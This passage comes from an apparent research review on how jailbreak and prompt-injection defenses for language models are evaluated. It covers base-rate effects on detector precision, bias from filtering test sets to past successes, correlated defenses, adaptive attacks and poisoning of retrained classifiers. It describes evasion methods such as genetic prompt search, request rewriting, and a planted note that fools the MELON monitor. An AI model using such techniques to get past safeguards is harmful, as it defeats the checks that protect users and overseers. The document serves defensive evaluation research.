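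Write τ for the share of events in the population and y for their share in the sample. In logistic regression, a common method for estimating probabilities, King and Zeng subtract this amount from the model's constant term:

ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (y / (1 − y)) ]

The other coefficients need no correction for the sampling. In terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, the correction is:

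odds in the population = odds in the sample × (τ / (1 − τ)) × ((1 − y) / y)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of working jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 95 of every 96 flagged requests are jailbreaks, so the detector's precision, the share of flagged requests that are jailbreaks, is about 99%.

Now suppose the detector screens one million live requests, of which 100 are working jailbreaks. Then τ / (1 − τ) is 1/9,999, and the odds that a flagged request is a jailbreak fall to about 1 to 105. Counting gives the same answer. The detector catches 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flags 9,999 (1%) of the other 999,900 requests, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real.

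The correction doesn't work on a filtered set alone, where y is 1, because the sample odds are infinite and the last factor is zero, so their product is undefined. Even with a good sample of harmless requests, τ has to come from another source. King and Zeng can get it from existing lists of wars. They have also developed methods that produce a range of answers when τ is unknown or known only within a range.

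They also warn that the two groups may enter the sample in different ways. If researchers compare liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans, the groups differ in more than cancer, because the patients also sought medical care and got the right tests. Similarly, a detector tested on red teamers' jailbreaks and ordinary users' questions may partly be distinguishing red teamers from ordinary users. The population correction can't fix this, because it takes the detection and false-positive rates as given.

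Few evaluations adjust for how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal AI agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors the team built and tested ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but it would raise 12 false alerts for every real one if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

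Some recent papers report precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a formula for it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defense that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if attacks make up 1% of interactions, 8.3% at 0.1%, and 0.9% at 0.01%. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since developers rarely know the base rate precisely.

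*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, uses base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It calculates a cautious figure from the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. This matters when a test finds no false alarms, because a detector that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%, enough to produce the 9,999 false alarms in the example.

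### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which scan a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit the usefulness of such systems more than missed attacks do.

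Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, which logs one million records a day. It suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records. Only 20 records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alarms that are real:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate per record | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
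| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers the share of alarms that are real by only nine points, while a hundredfold increase in false alarms makes nearly all alarms false. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson assumed that one security officer, who has other duties, handles all the alarms and would soon learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong. In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson concedes that nobody had tested this in computer security. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm once half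 of its warnings were false.

Axelsson also assumed the number of intrusions, and called for real measurements. But the conclusion holds even if that number changes a lot. Working jailbreaks in the million-request example are five times as common as intrusion records in Axelsson's, and the detector would still need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half its alarms to be real.

The argument is weaker when alarms don't go to a person. In the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first stage that uses little computation flags about 5.5% of traffic and passes it to a classifier that uses more. The system finally refuses about 0.05% of traffic. If attacks are rare, nearly all the first-stage alarms must be false, but each one only adds some computation. Low precision matters more if each alarm blocks a legitimate user or takes up an analyst's time.

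### Failed attempts among the alarms

So far, the live traffic in this example has contained only working jailbreaks and harmless requests. Real traffic also contains failed attempts, which the filter removes from the test set. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are failed attempts and the detector flags half of them.

| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreaks | 100 | 95 |
| Failed attempts | 10,000 | 5,000 |
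| Harmless requests | 989,900 | 9,899 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,994 |

If the aim is to stop harmful answers, only 95 of the 14,994 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.6%. If the aim is to spot people who are trying to break the model, the 5,000 alarms on failed attempts are also correct, and precision rises to 34%. But the detection rate falls from 95% of successful jailbreaks to about half of all 10,100 attempts, which a test on successful jailbreaks alone would not show.

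A defense can reasonably aim to stop only successful attacks or to catch failed attempts as well. Blocking a failed attempt prevents no harm in itself, but an attacker may fail many times before succeeding, and a provider that notices the failures can suspend the account before an attack succeeds. Testers should therefore state which aim they are testing for and how they label failed attempts.

AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack AI agents, shows how much a detector's results can depend on whether failed attacks are included. In the recorded runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks, 94.7% of the failed ones and none of the harmless runs. A rule that looks for these phrases separates successful attacks from harmless runs almost perfectly. But it does so by detecting the planted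 instruction, and it barely distinguishes attacks that succeeded from those that failed. If the test includes the 4,987 failed attacks as well as the 2,294 successful ones, only about a third of the rule's alarms are on agents that did what the attacker wanted.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. The 88% detector, which Abbasi and colleagues tested on a different benchmark, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions, 21.8% of failed attacks and 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if the other sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult.

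Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) deliberately include refused attacks in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. From harmful conversations with an agent, they built 1,644 matching versions in which the agent refuses partway through. They also built 947 versions of hijacking attempts in which the agent ignores the planted instruction. The benchmark labels these 947 as harmless, so a monitor that flags one is counted as raising a false alarm, even though someone did attack the agent. This rule suits the benchmark's aim of catching the moment when an agent commits to something harmful, but it would be wrong for finding attackers.

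### What published traffic figures count

To use any of these formulas on a real product, a developer needs the attempt rate and the false-positive rate in live traffic. Anthropic has published some of the most relevant figures, all for its weapons classifiers.

| System | Traffic | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for red teaming, *Constitutional Classifiers* | Claude.ai | Traffic refused | About 44% |
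| Later chemical-weapons system, *Constitutional Classifiers* | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Increase in refusals | 0.38 percentage points |
| Three systems in Cunningham and colleagues | First week after deployment | Queries refused | 0.036% to 0.073% |
| Newest system in Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Queries flagged | 0.05% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% directly with the earlier 0.38%. The drop is large, but the 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38% is a share of conversations, which may contain several queries. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on live traffic as a trial.

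None of these figures is strictly a false-positive rate, because the refused requests include any real attacks that the classifiers caught. The distinction hardly matters for the prototype, since it is implausible that 44% of Claude's users were asking about weapons of mass destruction. It could matter a great deal at a rate of 0.05%, which means 500 flags per million queries. If those queries included the 100 working jailbreaks from the example and the system caught 95 of them, 19% of its flags would be correct, compared with under 1% for the detector with a 1% false-positive rate.

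The flag rate doesn't give the attempt rate either. The attempt rate could be close to zero if nearly all the flags are false alarms, or well above 500 per million if the classifiers miss many attempts. Neither of the Anthropic papers reports how many flagged queries were real attacks. The classifiers also cover only a few kinds of weapon, so even a perfect count of true alarms would leave out jailbreaks for fraud, malware and other uses.

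A false-positive rate measured on one kind of traffic may not hold on another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations. With a threshold set to give 5% false positives on validation data, the monitor flagged only 0.56% of sessions in an external test of coding work. The paper also replayed successful attacks from an automated red-teaming agent but, unlike a typical filtered test, kept the original success rate. It could therefore report that the monitor would cut the rate of successful, unflagged attacks from 8.27% to 0.56% by catching about 93% of the successes.

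The attempt rate can also be estimated from public chat logs. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) sorted 2,224,629 conversations and labeled 73,941 as unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 as successful ones. If these labels are correct, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and about a third of those succeeded.

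But the labels come from automated toxicity scores, which don't account for what the user intended. A conversation counts as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages are toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's are. An insult that the model repeats could therefore count as a success, while a polite request for bomb-making instructions might count as normal. The data also include more than 78,000 conversations from two hacking conferences where people were invited to attack the models, so the 5% isn't an estimate for an ordinary chatbot.

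*JailbreaksOverTime* follows the popularity of particular jailbreaks through 2023, but it had to simulate their daily use. It drew jailbreaks at random from a sharing website, with probabilities based on users' votes. Votes may show which prompts people liked, but not how many people used them or what share of all requests contained them.

None of these publications measures the share of requests to a commercial chatbot that are jailbreak attempts, the share of those attempts that succeed, or the share of live alarms that are false. A provider could estimate all three by labeling a random sample of its traffic, including requests that no classifier flagged, but the sample would have to be very large. If 100 of every million requests were working jailbreaks, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

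## Whether results on past successes carry over to other models and attackers

A filtered set contains only attacks that succeeded against one model, called the reference model, at one time, using the methods the attackers happened to try. A guard's block rate on the set may be quite different from its block rate when it protects another model or faces another attacker.

### One guard, two block rates

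Suppose a guard blocks 90% of plain attacks, such as well-known role-play templates, and 30% of subtle ones, such as harmful requests reworded as routine office work. Within each kind, it blocks successful and failed attacks at the same rate. A tester sends the same 800 plain and 200 subtle attacks to a weak model and a strong one, then makes a filtered set for each model from the attacks that succeeded against it.

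| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks that succeed | 500 | 2 |
| Subtle attacks that succeed | 100 | 18 |
| Successes the guard blocks, on average | 480 | 7.2 |
| Block rate on the model's own successes | 80% | 36% |
| Block rate on all 1,000 attempts | 78% | 78% |
| Residual ASR | 12% | 1.3% |

The guard blocks the same attempts in both columns. It scores lower on attacks that succeed against the strong model because that model refuses nearly all the plain attacks, which leaves mostly the kind the guard is bad at blocking. Both percentages are correct for their own model, but comparing them doesn't show how good the guard is. They don't show which system is safer either, since the strong model with the guard lets through about a ninth as many attacks despite the guard's lower score.

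The strong model's developer may prefer to test on the attacks that succeeded on the weak model, because there are 600 of them instead of 20. The developer would then expect the guard to stop 80% of successful attacks on the strong model, when it stops 36%. The test could also favor the wrong guard. A second guard that blocks 60% of both kinds of attack would score lower than the first on the weak model's set (60% against 80%) but protect the strong model better (60% against 36%). A set filtered to successful attacks ranks guards correctly by residual ASR only for the model and attempts that produced it.

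The number of jailbreak prompts that work can vary widely between models. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested 100 public jailbreak prompts on six open models without a defense. 56 worked on Granite 4.1, 24 on Phi-4 and none on the other four. A test set containing only the successful prompts would reflect only the weaknesses of Granite 4.1 and Phi-4.

The other four models are not safe in general, though, and which models are strong depends on the attack. The study also tried attacks that spread a harmful request over four turns, with a monitor watching the conversation. These attacks succeeded at least some of the time on every one of the six models. Their highest success rate, 76%, was on DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts.

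Like the paraphrasing defense described earlier, Self-Denoised Smoothing can help one model and harm another. It has the model fill in hidden words several times and takes a majority vote. This lowered the ASR on Granite from 56% to 28% but raised it on Phi-4 from 24% to 36%. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the persuasion techniques that worked also differed from model to model, and that success carried over between models better in some directions than in others.

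### When one model's failures set the test

Designers of language benchmarks have debated the same problem. As models approached perfect scores on standard tests, some designers began to keep only the items that a reference model got wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a well-known example, tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. People wrote examples to fool a model, and the test sets contain only those that the model got wrong and human checkers confirmed. The designers wanted a benchmark that would stay difficult for longer and reveal weaknesses that ordinary examples miss. A filtered set of jailbreaks is built in much the same way, but it keeps the prompts that led to harmful answers instead of wrong ones.

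Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that this filter can remove tests of skills that the task requires but the reference model has already mastered. A new model that lacks one of these skills would lose few points. In the example above, only two of the attacks that succeeded against the strong model are plain, so a tester who used those attacks could easily miss that a new model falls for every plain attack.

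The filter also biases comparisons against the reference model. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 100 succeed on model A, 100 succeed on model B, and 40 of these succeed on both. On the attacks that succeeded on A, the ASR is 100% for A and 40% for B, although the models are equally robust. Selecting the attacks that succeeded on B reverses the percentages. A model similar to A that shares 80 of its failures would have an ASR of 80% on A's set, even if only 100 of the 1,000 attacks succeed on it too. Regression to the mean would lower A's 100% on a rerun, but the comparison would still be unfair.

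Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four datasets. They used each model in turn as the reference. They trained many simple classifiers on the reference model's internal representations of the examples, removed the test items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the rest. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining items, using copies trained separately from the ones used for filtering.

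The reference model fell in the ranking in nearly every case, often by several places, and never rose. The exceptions were among the weakest models, which already ranked at or near the bottom. The human-written examples in *Adversarial NLI* showed a similar pattern. RoBERTa-Large, the reference model for the last two of the three rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance.

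Phang and colleagues also found that filtering made the tests harder for every model, and that stronger reference models made them harder still. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest reference model. When all the scores are so low and close together, a few answers can change the order, so some instability in the rankings is expected. But this noise doesn't explain why the reference model in particular kept falling.

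They suggest that combining several reference models may reduce the bias, though this would take more computation. They also found that filtering favors items whose correct answer human labelers disagree about, and combining models would not fix that. The closest equivalent in a filtered set of jailbreaks is the failed attacks that graders wrongly marked as successful.

They conclude that adversarial filtering can still produce useful benchmarks, as long as researchers test a wide range of models and don't judge a benchmark's difficulty by the reference model's score. For jailbreaks, this means being careful with leaderboards that mix reference models and newcomers. For example, the leaderboard for the agent benchmark of 4,700 competition attacks described in the introduction includes models that were not in the competition. These models probably have an advantage, because none of the attacks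 were selected for succeeding against them.

Bowman and Dahl propose another kind of comparison, a competition that measures how hard it is to find valid failures of each system. In a test of guards, each guard would get its own attackers with the same budget.

### Three ways for defenses to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed did something close to this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, searching for new attacks against each of seven defenses. They wanted to know whether developers gain much by stacking defenses, which depends on whether a second defense catches what the first one misses. If two gates let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and r is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets through both is:

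p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If two gates each let through 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get through both. With a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% get through both.

But there are three different ways to measure whether defenses fail together, and results from one can't stand in for another:

| What the test holds fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|
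| The harmful request | Whether an attacker can get the same request past each defense, using a different prompt for each |
| The exact prompt | Whether one prompt gets past both defenses |
| Nothing, because the attacker faces the whole system | How often an attacker defeats all the defenses at once |

Rerunning a filtered set against several defenses gives the second measurement, but only for prompts that worked on the reference model. The other two measurements require a new search for attacks.

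Alotaibi and Ahmed used a genetic search, which repeatedly recombined stock sentences around each of 100 harmful requests and kept the most promising versions. They ran it three times on Vicuna-7B without a defense and three times with each defense. Which requests broke had an average correlation of 0.62 between undefended runs, as mentioned earlier. Each of these runs broke about 74 requests, so two runs typically shared about 67 successes, and each broke about 7 requests that the other did not. A test set built from one run's successes would therefore miss several requests that the same attack can break.

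Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the correlations between pairs of defenses ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The correlation between two runs of the attack against no defense was 0.62, and no pair of defenses exceeded it by more than 0.03, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The study therefore found no evidence that any two defenses shared weaknesses beyond the overlap between two undefended runs.

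Most of the correlation came from some requests being easier to jailbreak than others. After adjusting for how often each request succeeded without a defense, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Difficulty accounts for 83% of the correlation when estimated with a statistical model in which the difficulty of the requests is the only thing defenses have in common. On Llama-2-7B, a model that refuses more readily, the first adjustment removed only 34%.

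Sets filtered for successful attacks contain a larger share of easy requests. If attacks from such a set also work on another model or defense, the jailbreak prompts may have carried over, or the requests may be easy whatever the model or defense.

The team then ran the same 800 prompts, all from one round of searches, against every defense. On Vicuna, four of the seven defenses passed nearly all of the prompts on to the model unchanged, so prompts found while attacking one of these defenses also worked against the others. The undefended control showed that these four defenses were doing almost nothing. Without it, the result would have looked like strong evidence that attacks carry over between defenses.

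On Llama-2, one of the two activation probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the outcomes still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A filter for unusual characters and words blocked only 295, but the correlation was only 0.520, so it must have stopped many more prompts that would have worked.

When the team combined the six defenses other than the guard model and attacked the whole system, 57% of attempts on Vicuna succeeded. Counting the requests that had beaten each of the six separately would have given an estimate of 47%. On Llama-2, 6.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with an estimate of 1.3%. Based on the separate tests, all seven defenses together should have refused 60% of harmless requests on Vicuna, but the assembled system refused 83%. Some of the defenses change the prompt or the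 way the model answers, which affects how the others work.

### A guard that stopped one attack and missed another

The guard model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks both prompts and answers, was by far the best defense against the genetic search. It cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. It also stopped 98% of the shared prompts that worked on undefended Vicuna, as calculated in an earlier section. A tester who used only this attack's successful prompts would have had good reason to recommend the guard model.

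Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. It used a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Against the undefended model, it was much weaker than the genetic search, succeeding 22% of the time. But with the guard in place it still succeeded 19% of the time, six times as often as the genetic search.

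The 22% and 19% come from separate searches, so we can't use them to calculate an exact reduction on the same prompts, but the guard was clearly far less effective against this attack than we would expect from its 98%. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search wraps a request in sentences that the guard recognizes as a jailbreak, while the second attack rewrites the request itself until it looks harmless.

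The contrast is even sharper for a simpler filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught all 100 prompts that ended in a string of optimized gibberish but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search. Its block rate on a test set of past successes could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the mix of the two attacks.

A filtered set also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searched. On undefended Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded on only 15% of requests. The team then continued from that search's prompts, this time looking for ones that would defeat the perturbation aggregator, the defense that scrambles several copies of a prompt and takes a vote. In one of the three runs, 42% of the resulting prompts worked on Llama-2 *without* the defense, so the first search had missed many attacks that would have succeeded.

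These experiments used single-turn attacks on two older open models with 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial systems.

### Successes that the grader refused to judge

Some successes never enter a filtered set because the grader's own safety training makes it refuse to judge a harmful answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the main grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. The team sent these to a second grader from another developer, which judged all of them and labeled 167 as successful jailbreaks.

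The grader's refusals were concentrated where attacks worked. The genetic search accounted for 197 of them, and 152 of those were successful attacks, about a tenth of the search's total successes. None of the 240 responses was a refusal by the target model. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have underestimated the ASR by 7 to 9 points for the undefended model and for most of the defenses.

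A filter that keeps only attempts with J = 1 would discard all of these successes. If a grader tends to refuse when an answer is especially explicit, the filtered set will lack some of the most dangerous attacks. Testers can avoid this by recording refusals as a separate category and using a second grader, though that grader also makes mistakes. One of the authors labeled 197 refused responses without seeing the second grader's verdicts and agreed with them on 77%.

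### Attackers who have seen the defense

Attacks filtered for success on an undefended model were developed without the defense under test, so they were not built to evade it. An adaptive attack, in contrast, is designed or optimized against that defense.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, criticize the common practice of testing defenses on fixed collections of prompts that worked on earlier models. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed new prompts, scored them against the defended system and used the results to improve the next round. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

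| Defense | How it works | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens the input with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

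On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting had an ASR as low as 1% and MetaSecAlign had one of 2%.

The attack on MELON shows why past successes are a poor guide to how a defense will fare against new attacks. MELON runs the model twice, the second time asking it only to summarize the material it has read. If the model takes the same action in both runs, such as sending an email, the material probably contains a planted instruction. The adaptive attack added a note telling automated systems to ignore the planted instruction if they were summarizing the text, so the action no longer appeared in the second run. An attacker who didn't know about MELON would have no reason to write such a note, so a set of older successes is unlikely to contain one.

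An attacker can benefit from feedback even without inventing new attacks. Suppose a guard blocks 98% of 1,000 archived attacks that all still work on the target model. An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 48 tries on average to get one through, and can then reuse that attack's wording for other requests.

Nasr and colleagues gave themselves a large computing budget and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense. Their automated attack on the detectors could also see the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker often can't. They weren't trying to measure how hard the defenses are to break, and an attack success rate of 95% under these conditions doesn't mean that 95% of ordinary attackers would succeed. The percentages also aren't comparable between defenses, because the tests followed each defense's original setup.

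Testing with automated attacks can also understate the danger. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defense that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published image recognition defenses whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively.

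### Follow-up tests in 2026

Later tests also found a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on the small model Qwen3-4B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low ASRs on fixed attacks but ASRs of up to 50.0% on adaptive ones. Those are well below the figures of Nasr and colleagues, who used different attacks and models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that safety training had largely stopped well-documented tricks, such as encoding a request, but that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

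Fixed attacks can also hide differences between defenses. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), fixed prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B with a self-reminder, which states the model's safety obligations, and 7.0% of the time with spotlighting. Adaptive attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time with the self-reminder and 31.3% with spotlighting. Someone choosing a defense from the fixed-prompt results could easily have picked spotlighting, which adaptive attacks beat about twice as often.

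The paper's own defense has the target model review its answer before sending it, and how well this worked depended heavily on the model. Switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate by 7.7 points on Llama but by 35.3 points on Qwen, to 45.0%. A defense that relies on the target model's judgment has to be tested again on each new model.

An adaptive attack isn't always stronger than the attacks it starts from. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that first compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks. The researchers tested it by replacing words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, to make them look less like the prompts in the library. Of the 1,440 altered prompts, 232 got past the comparison and 20 (1.4%) produced a jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts.

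The researchers suggest that the rewording may have removed some of what made the prompts effective. The attack also measured its progress only by similarity to the library. Unlike the attacks of Nasr and colleagues, it had no feedback on whether a prompt got past the later checks or still worked on the target. Readers therefore learn little from the label "adaptive" unless the tester also reports what the attack optimized and how long it ran.

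Fixed sets are still useful. Many attackers copy jailbreaks they find online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attacks. A low block rate on past successes is also a clear warning, because the attacks that got through are already available to anyone who has the archive. A high block rate is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the defense stops attackers who don't try to get around it.

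### Defenses trained on past successes

If attackers will always find something new, a developer can try to learn quickly from each new success. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for this approach. It gives a defense a few successful examples of each of six attack strategies to adapt to, then tests it on new attempts.

For the best defense, a language model used the observed jailbreaks to write about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at many different harmful requests. The researchers trained an input classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts. They then placed it in front of three models and tested it on new attempts for requests that hadn't appeared in training. The benchmark used successful attacks for training but did not limit the test to them.

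After the defense had observed one example of each strategy, the ASR on new attempts of the same kinds fell by 99.6%. On variants the defense had not observed, it fell by 93.6%. For example, the defense might learn from requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and then face requests in Morse code. The reduction on these variants is still large, but it left 6.4% of the original ASR instead of 0.4%, which is 16 times as much.

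Even these variants are easier than a real attacker's could be, because the benchmark's designers specified them in advance instead of searching for ones that got past the newly trained classifier.

The benchmark also left out any strategy that never succeeded on a given model. This excluded only one of the 18 combinations of strategy and model, GPT-4o with many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The omission makes sense when measuring how much a defense lowers the ASR, since an ASR of zero can't fall. But a strategy that fails today may work after a small change or a model update, and a defense that learns only from successful attacks would have no examples of it.

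The approach also depends on the developer noticing successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can detect harmful answers after sending them, and used an automated grader as the ground truth. In practice, the classifier would get no examples of the kinds of jailbreak that the grader misses. Attackers can also exploit the process by poisoning the training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, corrupted 1% of the data and made the classifier flag up to 100% of certain harmless requests, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks containing a chosen trigger.

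A newer system, *DARWIN* (2026), keeps training its guard on examples from an automated attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The guard caught 95.0% of unsafe inputs on average across nine benchmarks. That average doesn't measure how well the guard would do against an attacker trying to defeat the finished version.

### Recognizing new and failed attempts

A trained detector recognizes new attacks better when they resemble the ones it was trained on. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on that type. It was nearly perfect on several types that had close relatives in the remaining data, but it missed 8% of the attempts of another type. Holding out whole types is therefore a more informative test than splitting similar prompts at random. Malware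 researchers use a related method, training on older samples and testing on newer ones.

*JailbreaksOverTime* found a much larger weakness when it tested a continually retrained detector on 2,800 prompts from two automated attacks that were new to the detector. About three-quarters of the prompts produced harmful answers. The paper's other monitor, which tries to separate the jailbreak wording from the request inside it, caught four times as many of the prompts overall and five times as many of the successful ones. The retrained detector therefore lagged less on the failed prompts than on the successful ones.

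This comparison doesn't show whether training only on successes makes a detector worse at recognizing failed attacks, because the two monitors work in different ways. To find out, researchers would have to train the same detector twice, once on successes alone and once on an equally large sample of all attempts, and test both versions on new attacks, including failed ones.

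## How computer security benchmarks choose their attacks

Laboratories that test antivirus software also discard attacks that don't work, and hardly anyone objects. Whether this precedent supports filtering jailbreaks depends on how security testers choose their attacks, how they check that an attack worked, and what their percentages are shares of. These vary between fields:

| Field | Attacks in the test | How testers know an attack worked | What the percentage is a share of |
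|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus products | Recent, common malware that runs on an unprotected computer | They run it and record what changes | Working samples |
| Network intrusion detection | Attacks that the organizers staged on a simulated network | They don't check each record, only label it as part of an attack | Connection records |
| Image classification | Altered versions of images that the model first labeled correctly | The model's label changes | Altered images, or only those that fooled the model |
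| Android malware research | Apps from stores and archives | They usually rely on antivirus scanners | Apps |

### Antivirus tests count only malware that works

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus vendors and testing laboratories, has published guidance since 2008. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016), which the members adopted in 2012, defines validating a sample as checking that it works, ideally in the same environment as the test. Testers who want the freshest samples may run the products first and validate the samples afterward, but they may count only the results on samples proven valid.

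AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2016) describes two ways to check a malware sample. The tester can run the file while monitoring tools log its activity, or run it, shut the computer down and look for changes on the disk. Either check can go wrong. Some malware behaves differently when it detects monitoring tools, and the software that compresses or protects a file may do things that look malicious. When a full check isn't possible, the tester should at least confirm that the file loads on a suitable system. This is much weaker evidence, similar to checking only that a chatbot's answer isn't a refusal.

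AMTSO does not accept a scan by antivirus products as validation of a sample, because scanners also flag broken files, vendors sometimes copy each other's mistakes, and the products used to choose the samples may be the ones under test. Jailbreak testers have this last problem when they use one model as both the grader and the defense.

Testers at the laboratory SE Labs first send each threat to a vulnerable computer to check that it works, then send the ones that worked to protected computers. The laboratory's *Endpoint Anti-Malware Testing Methodology* (2020) and *Enterprise Advanced Security Testing Methodology* (2022) both describe this procedure.

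For AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), another laboratory used telemetry, which is data on what computers encounter in everyday use, to choose 10,000 recent and common malware samples. It grouped variants of the same malware so that no single program would dominate. Twenty products first scanned the files. The laboratory then ran the files that each product's scans had not detected, and counted a miss unless the product prevented or reversed all the changes to the computer.

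The products stopped between 9,909 and 9,998 of the 10,000 samples. One product, Panda, detected 88.2% of the samples when it scanned them online but protected the computer from 99.2%, because it stopped many of the others once they ran.

The laboratory also counted false alarms on clean files and considered them when giving awards. The counts ranged from 2 to 54. F-Secure missed two samples but raised 19 false alarms, so it received a lower award than Microsoft, which missed seven samples and raised three false alarms.

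The laboratory began with slightly more than 10,000 samples and removed some that every product had detected, starting with the oldest. Removing them can't change the ranking, because each product loses the same number of detections, but it lowers every protection rate. If the laboratory had started with 20,000 samples and removed 10,000 easy ones, a product with 91 misses would have fallen from 99.5% to 99.1%. Because of this removal and the grouping of variants, a protection rate of 99.9% doesn't mean that the product stops 99.9% of real attacks.

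### Why this filter causes less trouble

A broken malicious file harms nobody, so a product that ignores it has made no mistake. A test that counted it as a miss would reward products for flagging everything. The same argument supports testing jailbreak defenses only on successful attacks, since a guard shouldn't be penalized for letting through a prompt that does nothing.

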